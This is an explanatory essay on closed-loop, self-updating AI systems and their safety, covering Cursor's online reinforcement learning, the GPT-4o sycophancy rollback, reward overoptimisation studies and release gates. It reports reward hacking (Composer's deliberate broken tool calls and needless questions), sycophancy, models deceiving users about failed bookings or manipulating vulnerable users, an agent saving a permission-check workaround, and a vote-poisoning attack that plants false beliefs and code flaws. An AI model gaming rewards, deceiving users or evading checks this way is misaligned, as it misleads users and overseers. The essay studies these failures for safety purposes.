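Closed-loop systems differ in what they can change and which steps run without a person. The changeable part may be a threshold, a prompt, stored notes, the model's weights (its learned parameters) or the update procedure itself. The steps that may run without a person are collecting the signal, proposing a change, testing it and releasing it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls these two dimensions "mutable scope" and "loop closure", and points out that they need not increase together. For example, one system might adjust a single number with no supervision, while another retrains billions of weights but needs an engineer's approval.

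| System | What may change | Usually automatic | Usually left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Weights | Collecting data, training, testing | Approving the release |
| Bandit algorithm | How often the system uses each of a few fixed options | Every step, including release | Writing the options |
| Self-edited memory | Notes and instructions that the model reads later | Writing and reusing notes, often with no test | Occasionally reading or deleting notes |
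| Online reinforcement learning | Weights | Collecting data, training, testing, sometimes release | Designing the reward and the tests |
| Self-modifying training | The reward, the tests or the training code | Potentially every step | Setting up the first version |

Even a loop that changes one number can do harm. If a fraud detector automatically raised its threshold whenever its precision fell, it would miss more of the remaining fraud each time fraud became rarer, because rarer fraud lowers precision.

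Scheduled retraining becomes a closed loop once the last step, deploying the new model, is automatic. For example, a script might replace a fraud model each night if a new one does better on last week's payments.

A *bandit algorithm* divides traffic among a few options and gradually favours the one with the best results. It might send 90% of requests to whichever of three prompts has the highest acceptance rate so far and spread the other 10% at random, in case the early lead was luck. The loop is fully closed, but its scope is small, so at worst it settles on the least effective of three prompts that a person has already read.

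*Self-edited memory* has a much wider scope, because the model can write almost anything into its notes. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that gets round a permission check to finish a task. If it saves the workaround as a reusable skill, it may apply it in later tasks, and a model trained on records of those tasks may learn to do the same. A loop can also go wrong without any change to the model's weights. *COBALT* (2026) tested language models that revised their code in response to feedback from faulty test cases. Even the latest models often satisfied the faulty tests instead of solving the task.

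In *reinforcement learning*, a training program scores each output with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In online reinforcement learning, the rewards come from real use. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published the most detailed accounts of it.

### A simple reward: accept or ignore

Cursor applied the method first to Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

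0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so developers don't have to program that rule or build a separate filter.

The training method, called a policy gradient, estimates how a small change in each weight would alter the average reward. The estimate is reliable only if the current model produced the data, so Cursor has a mathematical reason, as well as a commercial one, to release often. After every update, it has to release the new model and collect fresh reactions before updating it again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote.

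The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected, which is an improvement for anyone who finds unwanted suggestions distracting.

### Cursor's loop for Composer

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands much like the coding assistant in our running example. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle of about five hours:

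1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. A training program calculates new values for all the weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

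They argue for using real interactions mainly because a simulated coding environment can reproduce the computer fairly well but not the user. Models that imitate users introduce errors of their own.

Cursor measured the results for Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which compare outcomes between users assigned to different versions. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a reply) fell by 10.3%. These are modest but useful gains, though Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also do not say whether a person approves each version, which would make the last step of the loop manual.

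The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways that do not serve the goal. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to open files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never earned a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

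To see why training favoured this behaviour, suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example adds no reward or penalty. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

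In the other case, Composer asked needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Clarifying questions are appropriate when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalised asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

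Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because making no suggestion is often the right choice. For Composer, the same feature was a loophole. Exploiting it could even have raised the published share of edits kept, since a model that attempts only safe edits will have a larger share of them kept. That metric is therefore much more informative alongside the share of requests that lead to an edit.

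### The GPT-4o update: a bad signal and a failed review

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it very sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

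OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with current and former employees. Several candidate versions had reached the A/B tests. The winner, known internally as HH, also made people more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team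 had opened a chat channel to discuss it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback did not fully solve the problem. It restored a version from late March, known as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

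This update was not closed-loop optimisation in the strict sense, because people reviewed and approved it. It is still good evidence that user votes can reward the wrong behaviour. It is also evidence against relying on human approval alone, because the reviewers had a warning and released the model anyway.

### The case against closed loops

The safety argument against closed loops rests on four premises:

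1. The signal is only a proxy for the goal.
2. Optimisation finds the places where the proxy and the goal part.
3. Tests miss some of the resulting failures.
4. Changes reach users before anyone notices those failures.

If all four premises hold, a closed loop will sometimes make a product worse while the loop's own measurements improve. Each premise is true to some extent, but how much it matters depends on the system.

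### How good is the signal?

A fraud detector can optimise a signal that is close to its goal, because a chargeback usually means a real loss. User votes on a chatbot's answers match its goal less closely, because people may like an answer that is wrong or bad for them.

Defenders of user feedback reply that every training method relies on a proxy. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare answers using written guidelines, and their judgments may not match what users need. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They chose the heart-shaped "Love" reaction as their signal partly because it was linked to users staying with the chatbot. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared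 with 5% for thumbs-up votes.

But continued use is itself a proxy, and users left the reaction on only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The model Meta trained to predict these reactions was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to the chatbot's justified refusals.

Timing also limits what users can judge. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is rarely long enough for users to find a security hole.

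### Does optimisation find the gap?

The classic evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

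One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to its starting point at d = 10. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), but the score rises and falls in the same way.

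Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the decline. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores two points above average will be one point better on average, so a higher score still means a better answer.

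These were GPT-3-era models, but the pattern persists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Optimising only for the reward model's score raised that score continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Training stayed useful for longer when another language model regularly checked for unwanted behaviours and wrote penalties for them.

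Meta's experiment shows the same trade-off with real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the Love reward, then tested each on at least a million prompts:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
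| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not asked to leave. Per million responses, it received about 280 more hearts and produced about 21,000 more messages containing "bye".

Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking in the moderate version and consider it a healthy balance. Their result is a fair objection to treating all optimisation as dangerous, since an operator can stop before the peak of the curve. But "bye" was already almost three times as common in that version, and both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

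More feedback lets an operator optimise further, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the original model. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises √log M by only about 9%. The theory assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality, apart from noise. If users systematically prefer flattery, collecting ten times as many comparisons will just measure that preference more precisely.

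Fresh feedback is a better solution because it covers the kinds of responses the latest version gives. This gives loops like Cursor's an advantage over a single round of training against a fixed reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds of new feedback, though some remained after four rounds.

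### Do tests and users catch the failures?

Tests mostly cover problems that somebody has thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Similarly, Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that existing benchmarks do not measure communication style well, or how much effort the model puts into a task, although both matter to users.

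OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a failure that few people would have thought to test for. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which means it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

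The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which further reinforced the habit. Users and employees noticed the creatures, which no test had detected. The rewards came from OpenAI's own training rather than from users, so this was not a production loop. A closed loop could still amplify an odd habit in the same way.

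Cursor replies that real users are harder to fool than simulations. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model gets a higher score when it cheats in a simulation, whereas people trying to get work done will object. Every attempted hack then becomes what they call a "bug report". If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

This is convincing for failures that annoy users straight away, such as broken tool calls, but their annoyance helps only if it affects the reward or an engineer learns of it. The tool-call hack lasted until Cursor changed the training data, because the software was discarding the examples that would have counted against the hack.

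The argument is much weaker when users like the failure or can't see it. Users in the A/B test preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o, and a programmer may happily accept insecure code. Real use did expose the GPT-4o failure within days of the full release, but through written complaints from vocal users rather than through votes.

### Does speed make it worse?

A loop that releases a version every five hours can produce about 34 versions a week. If a security hole goes unnoticed for three months, up to 430 newer versions may have followed, each trained partly on reactions to its predecessors' code. Fixing the cause can also take time. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI discovered where the goblins came from, so it had to suppress them with an instruction in Codex.

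But a slow release can still reach users before anyone notices a fault. The faulty GPT-4o update went through several kinds of review and still reached hundreds of millions of people. A fast loop can also deliver a repair the same day, and if something breaks suddenly, engineers have only a few hours of changes to examine. OpenAI had combined several changes in the GPT-4o update, which made the cause harder to isolate.

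Fast loops are more worrying when the decline is gradual because comparing each version with the last can miss it, as with gradual drift. If a loop produces more than 30 versions a week, and each scores 0.1 percentage points lower than the last on a quality test with a two-point margin of error, the product will lose more than three points in a week. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one would reveal this, as long as the test measures the quality that is declining.

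### When the monitor becomes the target

A signal that works well for monitoring can lose its value once a system is trained on it. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 10% of good answers and 4% of bad ones. If 80% of answers are good, the overall thumbs-up rate is 8.8%. If a fault reduces the share of good answers to 60%, the rate drops to 7.6%, which gives the operator a useful warning.

Suppose the operator then trains the model on these votes, and it learns a flattering tone that adds three percentage points to the rate for every answer, good or bad. When only 60% of answers are good, the rate is 10.6%. The dashboard shows an improvement even though the product is worse than at the start. The rate changed mainly with the quality of the answers before training, but now it also changes with anything else that earns votes.

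Meta's Love score predicts how often users will give a model's responses a Love reaction. Across ten earlier models, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions, so Han and colleagues proposed using it to block bad releases. None of those ten models had been trained directly for Love reactions. When Meta did train a model for them, the score still correctly predicted an increase in Love reactions, but the model's answers became less helpful. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

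The problem is worse when the same signal is used both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source loop for code completion in which users' acceptance provides the reward, and an A/B test of acceptance rates then determines whether the new model goes live. OpenAI likewise used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes both as a reward for GPT-4o and as one of its A/B metrics. Such a test can show that training raised the signal among real users, but not that the signal still measures what it did before.

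Even an unbiased measure becomes misleading if an operator uses it to choose the best of several versions. If 20 versions are equally good and the test has a standard error of one point, the highest scorer will appear almost 1.9 points better than average by luck alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reward hacking to this kind of selection problem in statistics, because an operator first estimates the objective from data and then optimises against the estimate.

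An operator therefore needs some measurements kept out of training and version selection, such as a weekly sample of outputs that people check for correctness. The system is then not optimised directly for these measurements, but habits it learns from the reward can still spread to behaviour the reward does not cover. Baldo and colleagues found that patterns favoured by the reward model appeared even in the language model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

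## Experiments on systems that keep updating themselves

In a closed loop, the effects of a bad update may fade over many rounds, or they may lead to worse data and an even worse next model. Cursor's published results for its loop do not show how quality changed over months, so the evidence on long periods comes from simulations.

### A year of nightly updates

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ran in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it received 30 requests, searched for products and tried to buy suitable ones, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and the software fine-tuned a small set of added weights on them and on other recent lessons. Kongsilp regularly tested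 the model on 50 requests it had never trained on, with scores from 0 to 100.

The first experiment compared several judges, with five lives for each:

| Judge | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's reaction | 23 |
| No learning | 14 |

On day 7, the models that judged themselves without the user's reaction averaged 55, not far below the 62 averaged by models trained on true outcomes. By day 14, every self-judging model scored lower than it had on day 7.

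Five models that judged themselves after reading the user's reaction peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at an average of 5. A single model trained on true outcomes scored 61 on the last day. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the added weights, some meant to protect earlier learning, but the models declined with all four.

The models learned little except how to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something in 99%, but they chose products no better than before. A "collapsed" model had stopped buying. A handful of examples can teach or undo such a simple habit, but more complex skills may change more slowly.

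### When users thank the model for failing

Kongsilp next had a separate small model do the judging. It read the user's request and reaction but not the attempt. This judge never changed, so the shopping model could not influence it. It worked fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, and some warmly thanked the assistant for trying but left without buying anything. A second version of the judge mistook several of these thanks for success. Three of the five shopping models it judged fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57.

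A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. On day 14, four of its five models scored between 53 and 60. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for models trained on true outcomes. Learning from so few attempts may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not test this.

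Votes from real users can mislead in similar ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model trained to predict votes scored long answers above clarifying questions. The proportion of positive votes also varied by type of conversation, so the model could base its scores on the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. The team stopped using predicted votes as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

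A better reading of reactions cannot help when users don't know the outcome. Kongsilp tested this in a customer-service simulation where the agent changes bookings and orders in a database the customer can't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent after failed tasks, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons were failures. The table shows the share of exam tasks completed by the larger model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, before training and after 30 days:

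| Type of task | Learning from true outcomes | Learning from reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail (practised) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, so training may have narrowed its skills. These results come from three lives per condition, and Kongsilp did not run any lives without learning for comparison. The clearest difference is on airline tasks.

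Among the 97 two-week WebShop lives with at least one lesson, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that is getting worse produces more failures to learn from. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, 13% of its lessons are failures. If its success rate drops to 20%, that share rises to 47% with the same judge.

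The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that a separate judge taught in WebShop, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

Kongsilp's results may not apply to today's leading systems, which are much larger and may judge themselves better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop users. The third judge's instructions included an example almost identical to a case of giving up that had misled the second judge. The comparison with true outcomes isn't perfectly controlled, because under the other WebShop judges, models also got a second try at failed tasks and extra training on pairs of attempts.

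### Two loops that improved

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, built a loop that needs no numerical reward or human labels. They tested it on two text games: Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. The models had to work out the rules from the game's replies, which report events such as hitting a wall or reaching the goal. Each round had four steps:

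1. The model plays a set of games.
2. It reads the records and writes general lessons, such as likely rules and useful strategies.
3. A training program adjusts the model's weights so that, without the lessons in its prompt, it gives each next token about the same probability as a frozen copy that has them.
4. The updated model plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters initially won 7.3% of games, and 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt. After training built those lessons into its weights, it won 31.1% without the prompt. Lessons from a larger model helped less, perhaps because they described strategies the smaller model could not carry out. In Sokoban, a different model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% in the first round, but only to 7.8% when trained on raw game records instead of lessons.

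Results kept improving in later rounds, and by the third round the Frozen Lake model's replies were about 30% shorter. The model also largely kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions. Dong and colleagues attribute this to training on text the model wrote itself, since training on the frozen copy's text caused more forgetting. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own experience without a separate judge, but the games are tiny and their feedback is always correct.

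Another approach keeps the model's weights fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent an external memory where it could write a short rule after each conversation, such as what to do when a customer describes a particular problem. The agent handled 97 simulated banking tasks four times each, with a new conversation every time. Both this agent and a version without memory could search about 700 policy documents.

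| Average success rate | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | not tested |
| Memory, also shown the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

With corrections, Claude solved 26 tasks on the first pass and 48 on the fourth. Tablan and colleagues let the agent save rules to memory only after a conversation ended. If the only feedback was that it had failed, the agent could record what to avoid but not a guess at the right action.

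The study is good evidence that memory helps with recurring problems, but it gives little reason to expect help with new ones. On the first pass, the memory already contained lessons from many earlier tasks, yet agents with memory did not outperform agents without it by more than chance variation would explain. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory does more than store answers to a repeated test, because each conversation differs and the rules also helped another model. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9% when it used the memory Claude had built, but this test used the same 97 tasks.

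The feedback in this experiment was always correct, so the gains may also be smaller in practice, where feedback can be late or wrong. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, although they have released their data and test software.

### How harmless training weakens safety

A model can get better at its tasks while becoming more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. None of this material was harmful, but in all six possible orders, both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before. The average compliance rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

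They then mixed 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 training examples: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked suspicious. One method trained the models to give prepared safe answers. Another trained them to keep their original probabilities for the words of those answers. The table gives averages for three of the orders. "Wrongly refuses" refers to refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

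| | Mistral: helps with harm | Mistral: wrongly refuses | Llama: helps with harm | Llama: wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With original probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on safe answers almost stopped the models from helping with harmful requests, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Keeping the original probabilities mostly preserved each model's starting behaviour, which is good only if that behaviour was acceptable. The one benefit of training on tasks alone was that Llama became much less likely to refuse harmless requests, though this training seems to have made both models more compliant in general.

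Operators can also reduce the damage without any safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured each training example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example would change the model's weights. The examples with the largest gradients did the most harm to safety. Many required very short answers, while the models normally gave longer ones. Bach and colleagues then trained three models on four harmless tasks in sequence, using only examples with medium gradients. On average over the four stages, the three models complied with 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0% of harmful requests, compared with 36.7%, 44.2% and 16.6% after ordinary training. Choosing examples at random helped much less. Selecting them by gradient needs about 51% more computation.

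Both studies used fixed datasets and only three or four stages of training. A deployed system might update its weights that many times in a day, though each update could be much smaller.

### Agents that change their memory, tools and workflow

An agent can become less safe even if its weights are frozen. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that could change their weights, memory, tools or workflow in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). In the tests of weight changes, every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

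To test the effect of memory, they had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated household tasks, using only memories of harmless work. Safety fell sharply at first and did not recover. In longer runs, it was still declining after 800 steps.

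Memory can also cause a sudden change. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely until about round 60, when it started to offer refunds too freely. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues ran only ten test requests every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain. They also gave leading models invented histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. The models followed the shortcut in most cases, but never did so without the histories. This shows that models can learn the wrong lesson from past success, but not how often this would happen with real memories.

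The workflow experiment began with an agent that wrote one answer to each coding task. An optimiser searched for a better procedure and settled on writing three answers and picking one. This change improved coding and looks harmless, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers. Most of the drop may come simply from having three answers to choose from. If each answer has an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three are refusals only 4.8% of the time.

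The evidence on tools is weaker. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases when they reused a tool they had made earlier. There was no comparison with agents that write new code each time, so this result does not show that reuse made them less safe.

Shao and colleagues partly restored the coding agent's refusals by telling it to treat memories as references and make its own decisions. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that blocking a harmful action usually doesn't remove the memory or workflow that caused it, so the agent may try again.

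*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents that changed their workflow, skills, weights or memory lost abilities they had already mastered. For example, new memories can displace old ones that were still useful.

### Manipulation by users and of users

The mistakes so far were accidental, but a user can also manipulate a loop on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary account, who could write prompts and vote on the replies but could not edit the replies or access the training system. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of which came from the attacker. In a real product, every user would receive the resulting model.

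After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. When asked to write code, the model included a particular security flaw in 60% of its answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a standard evaluation would probably have missed the attack.

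Adding honest votes offered little protection. In the financial news test, the false answer still won 73% of the time when honest votes outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1. Limiting votes per account is therefore more useful than collecting more feedback.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to produce false claims in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 votes were malicious, only 16% of its answers about the invented animal were false. A different training method also reduced the effect. Hillel and colleagues did not test commercial systems, which may filter suspicious votes.

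Users can reinforce bad behaviour without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real example of a user praising answers they got by bypassing a model's safety rules.

Training a model on its users' votes can teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on the votes of simulated users. In a therapy setting, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while it gave the others suitable advice. An average over all users could easily hide the harmful behaviour. The descriptions of the users who rewarded it contained clues that they were gullible or dependent, which probably made them easier to identify than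 real people.

In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Kongsilp's customers similarly thanked an agent for failures they couldn't see. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the harmful behaviour barely decreased, but the model scored better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

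### What separates the loops that improved

Kongsilp's experiments offer the most direct comparison because they vary the judge and keep the model and tasks the same. In WebShop, only the models that learned from true outcomes reliably kept their gains. The successful loops built by Dong and Tablan and their colleagues fit this pattern because they also had accurate feedback, but they do not show how such systems would perform with inaccurate feedback.

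Even accurate feedback is only a proxy for the goal, as with the high rating for an unjustified refund. It can also cover too few kinds of work, as when Kongsilp's agent learned mostly from airline tasks.

The positive and negative studies differ partly because they measured different things. Dong and Tablan and their colleagues mainly measured success at tasks, whereas Shao and colleagues mainly measured safety. A loop can improve one while damaging the other. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Mistral's final score for code was between 53 and 54 with every main training method, but its compliance with harmful requests ranged from 1% to 70%, so an operator who tracked only code quality would have missed this variation.

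The experiments with positive results were also short. Tablan and colleagues' agents attempted each task four times. Dong and colleagues reported only a few rounds, although each round used at least 1,280 games, about as many attempts as Kongsilp's models made in six weeks. Decline can take longer to appear. Kongsilp had planned to stop the test of the third judge after 14 days, when four of its five models were close to those trained on true outcomes. Their decline became clear only because Kongsilp extended the test to 60 days.

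## Gates, human review and rollback

In Kongsilp's simulations, some models lost almost all their ability in one night, and a short test before the switch to the new version could have prevented this. Others declined over weeks, which a single test might well have missed. Operators can therefore combine several safeguards. A change would normally meet them in this order:

| Stage | What happens | Catches best | Can miss |
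|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test gate | The new version has to pass fixed tests | Crashes, known errors, loss of tested skills | Anything without a test |
| Shadow running | It answers real requests, but users get the old version's answers | Unusual real inputs, slow replies, jumps in the number of alerts | How people react |
| Small release | A small share of users get it | Frequent failures and complaints | Rare errors |
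| Waiting period | The release stays small until slow outcomes arrive | Late chargebacks, forgetfulness in long sessions | Harm that takes longer to appear |
| Human approval | A person decides whether to continue | Bad trade-offs, poorly chosen goals | Rare flaws, faults missing from the summary |
| Rollback | The operator restores an earlier version | Any failure that somebody has noticed | Harm already done |

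### Why a higher score is not enough

The usual automatic gate keeps a change if it raises the score on a fixed set of tasks. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested this rule on small language models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompt. The gate scored every edit on the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked the edits on 120 fresh ones. When no large improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. The most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points.

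A useless edit will often score slightly higher on 40 problems by luck, so a system that tries hundreds of edits will keep many useless ones. ZayxShawn's alternative runs both versions on the same problems and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It uses the remaining problems to play the betting game described earlier for monitoring error rates. The gambler bets half the money on the new version each time, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The system accepts the edit if €1 grows to €20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. Requiring €20 limits the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5%.

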